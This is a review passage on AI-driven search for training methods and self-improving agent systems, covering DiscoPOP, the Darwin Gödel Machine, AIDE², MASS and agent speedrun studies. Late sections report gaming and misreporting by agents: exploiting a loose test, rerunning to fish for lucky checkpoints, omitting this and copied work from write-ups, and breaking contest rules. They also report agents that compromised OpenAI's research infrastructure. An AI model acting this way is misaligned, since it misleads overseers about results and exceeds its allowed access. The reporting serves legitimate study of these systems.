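Other researchers have aimed this kind of search directly at training methods. An early example is DiscoPOP, which Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, found with GPT-4. Developers often fine-tune a language model on pairs of responses, one of which people preferred. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises the loss

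*L* = log(1 + e<sup>−βρ</sup>)

where ρ measures how far the model has shifted towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one since fine-tuning began, and β is a constant.

Lu and colleagues showed GPT-4 several existing loss functions with their scores and asked it to write a new one in code. They used each new loss to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model, scored the model on the dialogue test MT-Bench, and reported the score back to GPT-4. They tested only about 100 losses.

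In a smaller experiment on image classification, the loss functions GPT-4 proposed looked a lot like a researcher's. It first tried and tuned label smoothing, a known technique, then switched to a squared error, and finally combined the two. The best losses also worked on other networks and in training runs 20 times longer.

DiscoPOP blends the DPO loss with an exponential one:

*L* = (1 − *s*) × log(1 + e<sup>−βρ</sup>) + *s* × e<sup>−βρ</sup>

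The share *s* rises from 0 to 1 as ρ increases, so the exponential part dominates on pairs where the model already favours the preferred response.

DiscoPOP's measured gain over DPO was small. It scored 7.916 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.888 for DPO. Another model trained with DPO scored 7.810, so the two DPO models differed by more than DiscoPOP's lead. On AlpacaEval, which was not used in the search, DiscoPOP won 13.2% of comparisons with GPT-4 and DPO won 11.2%, each with a standard error of about one percentage point. The loss function with the highest MT-Bench score, 7.978, did worse than DPO on AlpacaEval. Lu and colleagues also chose DiscoPOP from among the candidates after seeing results on the new tests, which probably inflates its results a little.

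DiscoPOP's search scored losses directly on the final task, as *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) points out, so it did not have to cross a large gap between proxy and target. *Meta-Learning Objectives* instead developed losses on simulated robots and then transferred them to language models.

### Using fewer samples

When scoring a candidate program requires training a model, a search can test very few candidates. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes an open-source system from the company Sakana AI that is designed to find good programs with fewer candidates. The system favours parent programs that score well but have few descendants, and it checks whether a new program is a near-copy of an existing one before running it. It also learns during the run which of several language models produces the most useful changes.

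ShinkaEvolve took about 150 samples to beat AlphaEvolve's result on a standard test problem, which is to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Lange and colleagues say earlier systems typically needed thousands of samples.

They also used it on mixture-of-experts models. Training these models requires an extra loss to stop them from sending nearly every token to the same few parts of the network, called experts. The search started from a loss used in popular open models and ran for only 30 iterations, training a 556-million-parameter model each time. The search added a penalty that takes effect when an expert receives far less than its even share of tokens.

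The new loss kept a consistent advantage when Lange and colleagues trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model on about 15 times as much data. This is encouraging evidence that a loss found by training only a few dozen small models can transfer to a larger one. But the larger model is still far smaller than leading ones, and they compared the new loss with only one existing loss.

### Comparisons with simpler searches

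As with neural architecture search, other researchers then asked how much the search itself contributed. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested two simple alternatives. Repeated sampling asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. Sequential sampling also shows the model some earlier programs that ran successfully, but picks them at random and ignores their scores. The table shows how often each one matched or beat a more elaborate system:

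| Tasks | Elaborate system | Repeated sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical problems, $20 per method on each | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Ten programming contests, 50 programs each | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Ten machine learning competitions, 24 hours each | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The mathematical comparison used only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem because of the expense, so some of those results could be luck. AlphaEvolve also remained far ahead on one problem, fitting as many spheres as possible around a central one in 11 dimensions so that they all touch it. It fitted 593, while the simple methods fitted 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. Gideoni and colleagues think AlphaEvolve had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts.

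Such knowledge can make a big difference. ShinkaEvolve found its best-known packing in all three runs with its usual prompt, which contains expert hints about packing circles, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt.

Changing the problem helped even more. On the uncertainty inequality problem, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to allow a wider class of solutions, and ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482. This human change to the search space improved the bound by about 20 times as much as the original search had.

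*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) describes a method that keeps only the best program so far and prompts a language model for many edits to it. Using open models with 20 to 32 billion parameters, the method narrowly beat AlphaEvolve on circle packing and the Erdős problem but did worse on a third problem, about sums and differences of sets. It also beat repeated sampling on circle packing, so keeping the best program helps on that problem.

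Lange and colleagues had found the opposite in their own tests, where always editing the best program worked well at first but soon stalled. The number of samples may explain the difference. Beck and colleagues drew 512 edits per round and needed 14 rounds, or about 7,000 programs, to find their best packing, while ShinkaEvolve used 150 programs. The more elaborate methods may still be worth using when each test requires training a model.

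Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 121 runs of four such systems in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*. About 30% of the lines added during a typical run were identical to lines the search had deleted earlier. On mathematical tasks, they also took programs from partway through a run and tuned only the constants, using 24 evaluations for each program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best one from the full run. Much of the later search had therefore been an inefficient way to tune constants.

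Audits of neural architecture search found similar results, but for a different reason. Random networks from those search spaces were good because people had designed the spaces well, whereas random samples from a language model are good mainly because the model has already learned a lot about programming and mathematics. The baseline studies therefore show that elaborate evolution often adds little to the language model, but they don't show that the model adds little to human work. If most of the gain comes from the model, these searches should improve mostly as language models do.

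Beck and colleagues tried to improve the language model during the search by adjusting its weights to reward better programs. On circle packing, the average program improved, but the best program was worse than the best one found when they changed the weights randomly, without any learning. A search for discoveries depends on rare excellent programs, and training that raises the average can make them rarer.

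### A test on language-model training

Most of these comparisons involve mathematical puzzles. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, ran one on training itself. Each method had 24 hours of GPU time to improve a language model with about 50 million parameters, using training runs of five minutes. Most methods could change only 14 settings, such as learning rates and the number of layers. In one version, a language model could edit any of the training code. The results are averages of three runs, in bits per byte of text, where lower is better:

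| Method | Best result |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 0.991 |
| Language model choosing the 14 settings (Qwen3.5, 27 billion parameters) | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 0.9873 |
| Language model editing the code (same Qwen model) | 0.9814 |
| Language model editing the code (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a standard tuning method | 0.9768 |
| Hybrid of a standard method and Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

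TPE, a method from 2011, tied with a leading language model from early 2026. The comparison also favored the language models, because the budget excluded the time they spent writing proposals. When the Qwen model could only choose settings, it did worse than random search. Its knowledge of code helped little there, and it kept trying settings close to the original ones.

The hybrid did best, with CMA-ES, a standard method, tracking which settings had worked and the language model able to replace its suggestion on 30% of trials. The two seem to complement each other, since the language models learned poorly from a long list of past trials.

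The code-editing results are also relevant to feedback because they show that stronger language models can make this kind of search more productive. A Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters made almost no progress, the 27-billion-parameter version did much better, and Claude Opus 4.6 did better still, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was no better than the larger Qwen model. However, none of the models tested had become stronger through an earlier round of the search.

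## Systems that rewrite their own improvement procedure

Most of the searches described so far could not change the code that ran them, although EURISKO could edit its own heuristics. Since 2023, several groups have built systems in which a language model rewrites the program around it. This program, called the scaffold or harness, contains the model's prompts, tools and memory, and often the rules for choosing what to try next. If the scaffold also does the rewriting, a good edit could improve later edits.

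### The decisive test

A higher task score does not show that a system has become better at making improvements. The decisive test is to have the versions from before and after self-improvement each try to improve the same third system, using the same language model and the same budget. If the newer version repeatedly produces better results, the earlier self-improvement has made the system better at searching for improvements.

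If the newer version also ran on a newer model, its gains might be due to the company that trained the model rather than to the system's own changes. A larger budget would cause a similar problem. Both versions edit the same third system, so neither benefits from starting with better code. If a system retrains its own model, the weights are part of what has changed, so researchers have to hold fixed the model that runs the third system instead.

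### From proof to testing

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would not need such a test. It can rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that the change helps. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), the proof must show that switching to the new program now has higher expected utility than continuing to search and perhaps switching to something else later. Every accepted change is therefore the best available choice, given the axioms and the utility function that people supplied.

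Nobody can prove that a change to a modern AI system will improve it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool might confuse an agent whose model learned to work with different tools, even though it seems certain to help. Practical systems therefore make the change, run the new version and score it. This makes self-modification feasible but doesn't guarantee improvement, because a harmful change can score well by chance.

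### STOP: an improver applied to itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program called an improver. It takes another program and a way to score it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the best. Since the improver is itself a program, it can take its own code as input:

*I*<sub>t</sub> = *I*<sub>t−1</sub>(*û*, *I*<sub>t−1</sub>, *L*)

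Here *I*<sub>t</sub> is the improver after *t* rounds, *L* is the language model, and *û* scores an improver by how well it improves programs for some ordinary task. The loop changes only the improver's code, not the model, the task or the scoring.

The task was to work out a hidden rule from ten-bit strings, some of them mislabeled. With GPT-4, average performance on new examples rose over one to three rounds, though individual runs sometimes got worse. GPT-4 wrote improvement procedures that used known search methods, such as keeping several good candidates or trying bolder changes early on. With GPT-3.5, only 12% of runs improved by at least 3%, and average performance fell. The loop therefore needed a sufficiently capable model to raise average performance.

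Zelikman and colleagues then tested the original improver and one produced by four rounds of self-improvement on five new tasks. The new improver did better on all five. Its programs scored 75.1% on a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, compared with 21.2% for the original's, and 22.1% on an assignment problem, compared with 20.6%.

This is close to the decisive test, because both improvers used the same model and worked on something new. But they were improving ordinary programs, not other improvers, and Zelikman and colleagues note that an improver can get better at improving programs without getting better at improving improvers. The original improver was also very simple, which left plenty of room for gains. The team did not think STOP's scaffolds were better than those of human experts, and the experiment ran for too few rounds to show whether the gains would level off.

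### The Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP keeps one improver at a time, so a bad rewrite can spoil the rounds that follow. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) instead keeps an archive of coding agents, starting with one that can only run commands and edit files. In each iteration, the system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The resulting agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. The archive includes agents that score worse than their parents, because their descendants might do better.

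Zhang and colleagues ran this for 80 iterations with a fixed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, making the edits. The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents gained better editing tools, ways to manage long contexts, and a step that reviews proposed solutions. The review step may use more computation per task, which could account for some of the gain.

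Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent made all the edits, so the agents it produced never made further improvements themselves. According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, a Chinese overview of self-improving AI, this version reached 39.0% on SWE-bench, compared with 50.0% for the full system. About 19 points of the full system's 30-point gain therefore came without any feedback, and feedback may account for the other 11.

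This is some of the better evidence for a working loop, but it is not quite the decisive test, because the two searches soon had different agents to edit and so the improvers were not working on the same third system. Chance could also explain part of the difference, since one lucky edit early in a search can affect everything after it. Another version, which always edited the latest agent and kept no archive, also did worse than the full system.

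Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that codes better will also modify itself better, because modifying an agent is a coding task. However, deciding what to change is different from writing the change. *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that people designed the step that tells a DGM agent what to work on, and that DGM cannot change this step. The paper's own system can. DGM also cannot change its archive's rules or its benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues left retraining the model for future work because of the computing it would require.

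### Choosing parents by their descendants

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, by Wenyi Wang and colleagues, addresses the fact that an agent that codes well may not produce descendants that code well. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that the system scores each agent by the combined results of all its descendants. Suppose one agent scores 50% and its descendants solve 60 of 200 test problems, while another scores 40% and its descendants solve 90 of 200. DGM would tend to favour the first agent, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually favour the second.

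Agents with few descendants provide little evidence, so the system draws a random estimate of each family's success rate, and these estimates vary more for families with fewer results. It then expands the family with the highest estimate. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, knowing each family's true long-run value would be enough to imitate a Gödel machine, but a real search can only estimate that value from the descendants it has already tested.

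This measure is closer to what a self-improvement loop requires than an agent's own score, but it doesn't separate an ancestor's skill at editing from the quality of the code its descendants inherit. Separating them would take the decisive test, in which the ancestors edit the same third system.

The published scores don't settle the matter either. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine on a set of 60 SWE-bench problems and 78.3% for a later system using a newer Qwen model. Neither score can be compared directly with DGM's 50.0%, because the models and test problems differ.

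### AIDE²: eight days without people

AIDE², from the company Weco AI, tries to improve an agent that does AI research rather than one that fixes software. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on tasks such as training a model or designing an algorithm, within a fixed dollar budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code, and the system keeps the new version if its solutions score higher on hidden data. The models stayed the same throughout, with Claude Opus 4.7 in the outer loop and Gemini 3 Flash in the inner one.

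Over eight days, the main run tested 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The research agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by a production agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

Srikanth and colleagues then tested agents from the main run on four benchmarks that had played no part in the search:

| Benchmark | Original agent | After 47 steps | After 85 steps | Weco's human-designed agent |
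|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine learning research) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

These gains are real at a fixed budget, and the weather result is striking because the search included nothing like it. But on three of the four benchmarks, nearly all the improvement came by step 47, and the later rewrites clearly helped only in programming contests.

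Many of the edits were ones a good engineer might try. The original agent put its entire history into each prompt, while the final one used short summaries. Its prompts were typically 7 to 50 times smaller, depending on the benchmark, which left money for more attempts. The final agent also divided its attempts among five general strategies instead of always editing the best solution so far. One new rule, meant to avoid choosing solutions with lucky scores, never changed a choice in the benchmark runs.

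During the main run, Weco's human-designed agent made all the rewrites. The research agent improved but did not rewrite itself, so the seven accepted changes provide no evidence about whether its improvements would help it make further ones.

Srikanth and colleagues tested feedback separately, in what they call the ignition test. They had the agent from step 47 try to improve itself, and had the human-designed agent that had produced it try to improve it too. Each made three runs of 50 steps. The average final grade was 0.780 for the step-47 agent's runs and 0.782 for the human-designed agent's. The step-47 agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps, while the human-designed agent took about 40.

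This is the closest any of these projects came to the decisive test, and Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. The final grades varied between runs, and they say that enough further runs would be prohibitively expensive. The test was also demanding, because the step-47 agent had to beat a strong human design instead of the simple agent it came from. If grades near 0.78 are close to the limit for this model and these tasks, the final grades could not separate the two improvers even with more runs. The number of steps would be more informative, and the newer agent looked better on that measure. Weco has its own four-level scale for self-improvement. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 reports that Weco claims only to have reached the level at which self-improvement is more cost-effective than human development, not the next level, at which the improved agent is a better improver.

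### Multi-Agent Self-Supervision: retraining the model

All the systems above leave the language model unchanged. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, MASS, that also changes the model, in this case the open model Qwen3.6-27B. Each cycle has two stages. In the first stage, the model writes a plan for a team of its own copies, setting out each copy's role, what it must report back and the order of work. It runs the plan on a research task, compares the result with its previous best and revises the plan. In the second, it runs each task's best plan 18 times, ranks the results and trains on records of the best attempts, with the plan removed from the main prompt. The search procedure, the agent's tools and the training recipe stay fixed.

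Lee and colleagues completed two cycles. On three research tasks kept out of training, outside AI judges preferred the first retrained model's work to the original's in 53.9% of comparisons, and the second's to the first's in 60.8%. The gain was larger in the second cycle, but the first retrained model won most comparisons on only one of the three tasks, so this is weak evidence of acceleration.

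The retrained model also seemed to write better plans. When the original model carried out plans written by both versions, the retrained model's plans won 64% of comparisons. This resembles the decisive test, since the same model carried out all the plans. However, the comparison covered 12 tasks, and the retrained model had trained on successful attempts at eight of them, so it may have learned to handle those tasks rather than to plan in general. Each version also carried out and judged its own candidate plans during the search, so the comparison does not separate skill at planning from skill at those other steps.

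Training mostly taught the model to use abilities it already had. Without being told to, the original model delegated work to a copy in 1 of 110 attempts, the first retrained model in 48, and the second in 87. The first retrained model's win rate fell from 62.4% to 53.5% when Lee and colleagues told both it and the original to form a team. On MLR-Bench, a test of machine learning research, the average score rose from 1.58 to 2.40 out of 10 over the two cycles because the model finished 50 of 60 papers instead of 31. The finished papers scored slightly lower on average. Scores on two coding benchmarks also fell by one to two percentage points.

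### A first working loop, or tuning under a ceiling?

People who build these systems tend to see them as early forms of recursive self-improvement. Sakana AI, whose researchers worked on both DGM and MASS, calls its projects practical milestones towards it and places agents that rewrite their own underlying models in a later phase. On this view, the underlying model stays fixed because of today's budgets, not because of a limit in the method.

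The AIDE² results give this some support, because a better scaffold can raise scores as much as a better model can. On ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash with the final research agent scored 1,858, while the more expensive Claude Fable 5 with the original agent scored 1,796 on the same budget. But on MLE-Bench, Fable 5 did about equally well with either agent. Some scaffold improvements may only make up for weaknesses that better models don't have.

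Sceptics think these systems automate engineers' work around a model, and that the model limits how far they can improve. In Der Spiegel (2026), interviewee Yang objects that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and the article adds that AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results. The first objection is only partly true of DGM and AIDE², because people chose the scaffold as the thing to edit but the systems chose the edits. The second matters less when a benchmark scores the results. However, *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) explains that with a fixed benchmark, improvement slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything the benchmark can distinguish.

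There is also a theoretical argument for a ceiling on self-improvement. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) shows that if the model and other resources are fixed, a single unchanging program could simulate everything a self-editing agent does. Editing the improver therefore cannot make problems computable that were uncomputable with those resources. This is a weak limit in practice because it concerns what an agent could ever compute, not how long it would take, so a self-improvement loop could run much faster without reaching it.

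The measured results support a narrower version of the sceptics' view. AIDE²'s gains mostly levelled off within one run, and DGM could achieve much of its gain without improving the agent that made the edits. But the results do not show that feedback is absent. DGM did better when its agents took over the editing, and the ignition test was too small to rule out a useful speedup.

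## AI agents set to improve training methods

In AlphaEvolve and similar systems, the language model only writes the next change, and a fixed program runs the rest of the search. A research agent runs the search itself. It chooses which experiment to run, reads the results, decides whether to repeat an experiment that gave a surprising result, and revises its plan, often over several days.

*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, an August 2026 study by Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, describes an agent that investigated why a method failed before dropping it. The agent, running Moonshot's model Kimi K3, tried an existing optimiser called SOAP on a small language model. The loss ended at 4.79, compared with about 3.31 for a relative of Muon, another optimiser. A blind search would have discarded SOAP at this point, but the agent built a tiny artificial problem on which SOAP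 also did badly. It found that SOAP's steps were almost at right angles to the gradient, so they barely reduced the error. It then changed how SOAP updates one of its running averages, and the loss on the language model fell to 3.57. This was still worse than the relative of Muon, so the agent dropped SOAP, having shown that the fault it found did not fully explain the poor result.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

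Much of the public evidence on agents and training methods comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest run by Keller Jordan. Contestants train a 124-million-parameter language model until its loss on held-out text falls to 3.28. In the original version, the shortest training time wins, and contestants can change almost anything, including the architecture and the low-level GPU code.

A later version, Track 3, isolates the optimiser. The model and data are fixed, and contestants may change only the optimiser, the initial weights, and settings such as the learning rate and its schedule. The winner is the entry that needs the fewest training steps, however long each step takes. Because the loss varies by chance between runs, each entry must pass a statistical test over repeated runs.

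This track suits agents because each run needs little computing power, the score is a single number, and people compete on the same task. But it is a small proxy for training leading models. An optimiser that needs fewer steps may do more calculation per step, and Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that methods from the speedrun would scale up.

### The record in May

*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how Prime Intellect first gave the optimiser track to two agents for two weeks in spring 2026. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5. Together they made about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 GPUs. Claude finished with a new record of 2,930 steps and Codex reached 2,950, compared with the human baseline of 2,990.

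The agents depended heavily on human contestants, who were publishing new methods throughout the two weeks. Claude built its record around Contra-Muon, a Muon variant that a contestant had posted publicly. Claude had stopped working, and it found Contra-Muon only because the researchers restarted it, which led it to check the latest submissions. In one round, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent beat the baseline.

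Prime Intellect's staff also stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check what the agents were doing, but also when an agent broke the contest's rules or concentrated too much on one method. In the first round Claude spent about 22 hours idle, because it kept declaring the search exhausted and waiting for instructions. Codex hardly ever stopped, but it could spend hours adjusting the same few settings.

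Some of the agents' mistakes were basic. They sometimes tested a new optimiser without retuning the learning rate, which made promising methods look bad. They also kept adding components and rarely checked whether the old ones still helped. When Claude did one thorough round of removals and retuning, its record improved by about 20 steps, a third of its final lead over the human baseline.

The May study therefore shows agents speeding up one part of a human research community's work. It provides little evidence about a closed loop, in which agents would also have to supply the new ideas.

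### Eighteen models in August

In the August study, Prime Intellect removed the outside help. It ran 153 attempts with 18 models, which had no internet access and received no instructions during the work except an automatic prompt to continue. Each agent had eight H200s and a training script that needed 3,290 steps, and was told that a better method existed. The best human result at the time was a claimed record of 2,600 steps, 690 fewer than the script needed.

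To claim an improvement, an agent had to run its training recipe eight times with random seeds it could not change. The average loss had to be slightly below the target, by enough that the chance of passing by luck was about one in a thousand. Models had exploited a looser test in earlier runs. This time, a separate monitor found no cheating in hundreds of reports.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of gap closed | Time to best result |
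|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 days |
| Kimi K2.7 | 3,240 | 3,240 | 7.2% | 1.6 days |

Small differences in this table mean little, because two runs of the same model were typically about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. Prime Intellect also started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising, so the table shows results from good runs. But the difference between the top and bottom models is much larger than the variation between runs, and Fable 5 and Opus 5 led whether Prime Intellect compared models by time, number of experiments or amount of text written.

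No run produced a fundamentally new method. Almost every model found the same winning ideas, all similar to published ones, and the differences in their results came from how they ran their experiments. Weaker models abandoned a whole family of methods after one bad run, or treated a crash in their own code as evidence against the idea they were testing. Grok 4.5 twice rejected a useful kind of normalisation because of its own scaling bugs.

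Stronger models repeated borderline experiments on three seeds and used eight only when the result looked promising. They also revisited old results, since a change that did nothing in one recipe may help in another. Opus 5 set a new personal record by retuning a setting it had already worked on. Kimi K3 deleted two components that had produced its previous record, because a newer one had made them useless. When Fable 5 could find no more gains from single changes, it tested pairs of changes that each made results worse alone but helped together.

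The agents also improved on their instructions. Prime Intellect had given them a slightly high estimate of the random variation between training runs, and in 62 of about 100 runs the agent made its own measurement. In 42 it also found that repeating a training run with the same seed gives a slightly different loss, because GPU calculations are not perfectly repeatable, but that this variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds. An agent that knew this could compare two recipes on a shared seed and detect smaller gains with the same computing power.

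It is unclear how much the lack of new methods matters. Genewein and colleagues write that most past progress in algorithmic efficiency came from combined incremental changes. Fable 5 closed most of the gap this way, but it drew on ideas that people had published. A loop without people would have to keep producing new ideas, and neither study contains an example of an agent doing so. Prime Intellect is unsure whether this is a real limit or a result of the speedrun's narrow rules.

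The gain is also modest. Cutting training from 3,290 steps to 2,726 is a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.2 if every step needs the same computation, and less if the new steps need more. Wen and colleagues found that the advantages of new optimisers shrank as models grew, so the gain could be smaller for a large model.

The study's results for the models doing the search are more encouraging for a self-improvement loop. GPT-5.6 Sol closed over four times as much of the gap as GPT-5.5, and Kimi K3 did far better than Kimi K2.7, although the later models also ran for longer. Models that are better in general appear to be better at improving training methods too. Nobody has tested whether the optimisers they found would help produce a model that is even better at this.

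### Why other speedrun tests gave lower figures

In *NanoGPT-Bench*, a similar test by the company Intology, agents recovered only 9.3% of five months of human progress. They had about 2.7 days on one machine with eight GPUs and no internet access. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), by Bingchen Zhao and colleagues, has 19 tasks. In each, an agent receives one record-holding program from the speedrun's history and tries to match the next record. Agents recovered less than about a fifth of the human speedup without hints, and less than half even with a description of the method to implement.

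The choice of model probably explains much of the difference. In Prime Intellect's August study, the older GPT-5.5 closed 8.1% of the gap, about the same as the figure from *NanoGPT-Bench*. The 2025 benchmark used even older models.

The result also depends on how long the agent runs. Fable 5 had closed about 41% of the gap after a day, so half of its improvement came during the following week. A shorter test would have missed most of that later improvement. Reporting the best of several runs further raises the share of the gap closed.

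The tests also measure different things. The 2025 benchmark scored training time, so an agent with the right idea could still fail because its code ran slowly, whereas the optimiser track counts only steps. The benchmark also tested one particular improvement at a time, while an agent on the optimiser track can make up for missing one idea by finding several others. Newer models may also have read about more of the useful methods during training. The percentages therefore aren't directly comparable, and the rise from 9.3% to 81.7% doesn't mean that agents became nine times better at research.

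### Asked to invent a method

InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI, gives less credit for combining known ideas. An agent must produce a new training technique as good as one from a recent paper its model has never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results.

The paper they chose introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a way to train a language model on its own mistakes. The model takes a failed attempt and feedback on it, such as an error message, and recalculates how likely each word should have been. Training then moves the model towards those probabilities when it does not have the feedback. This gives it guidance on every word, while ordinary reinforcement learning often gives a single reward for the whole answer.

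Epoch gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to beat a strong existing method, without internet access. On a generous assessment, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying earlier methods, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar training times and counted only the changes the task allowed, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

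Both agents exaggerated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. They recognised in their own records that this would inflate the scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In their write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and Sol did not mention them. Both agents also described at length mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they had used. In a CIFAR-10 speedrun, some of Fable 5's apparent speedup came from breaking the rules.

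This is a serious problem for a closed loop, because the next round builds on gains that do not exist unless people check every result, which keeps them as a bottleneck. Prime Intellect avoided the problem by fixing the seeds and the statistical test in advance, but that is much harder to do when the agent is supposed to invent something unexpected.

By the time Epoch finished the study, newer models had come out that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. This should have made the task much easier, but they still did not fully solve it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Its write-up omitted this, although the model had searched the starting code for the method's name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several bad results. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and even then no model matched the original score. Implementing a known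 idea was therefore also difficult, as it had been for the agents in the 2025 speedrun benchmark.

The comparison sets a high bar for the agents because SDPO is a success selected from a large field in which many people tried ideas that failed. Epoch has not reported how often a human researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours would invent something as good, and the test covers only one method so far. It is good evidence that these models could not reliably produce a result like SDPO on request, but weaker evidence about how they compare with a typical researcher.

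### Two unpublished research questions

Some research has no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional money for GPUs, and full internet access. The papers' authors then reviewed its work as if it were a conference submission.

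They rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and the directions they first proposed were close to those the human authors had taken. But the agents tested these ideas on small datasets they had assembled or generated themselves, then presented weak negative results as important findings.

The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the problems that the human authors later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and dozens of rounds of review never produced an acceptance. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course, though they finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

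Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and two papers are a very small sample. Still, the scores were so low that reviewer bias probably doesn't explain the whole result.

The study directly tests an assumption behind many forecasts of recursive self-improvement, that researchers will hand over whole projects and get back useful results. The best speedrun agents, Fable 5 and Opus 5, returned to old ideas at the right times, but they had a measured loss for each change they made. The agents in this study had no such measure and rarely recognised that an approach had failed.

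### Agents at work inside OpenAI

AI companies can observe agents doing real research, but outsiders have to rely on the figures the companies choose to publish. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from November, estimates that in October agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day for one researcher.

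Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so the rates depend on their choices as well as on the agents. A doubling since March may understate the agents' improvement if staff have been delegating harder work over time, or overstate it if they have learned which tasks to keep for themselves.

An earlier OpenAI report, also called *Research acceleration* (September 2026), shows more clearly what people still do. By mid-August, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in the research organisation. But over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

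Researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's computing power had grown a lot too. OpenAI does not expect overall progress to speed up by as much as these figures, because the work that is hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and computing power will limit the number of experiments. Security problems can also slow research. In July, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks.

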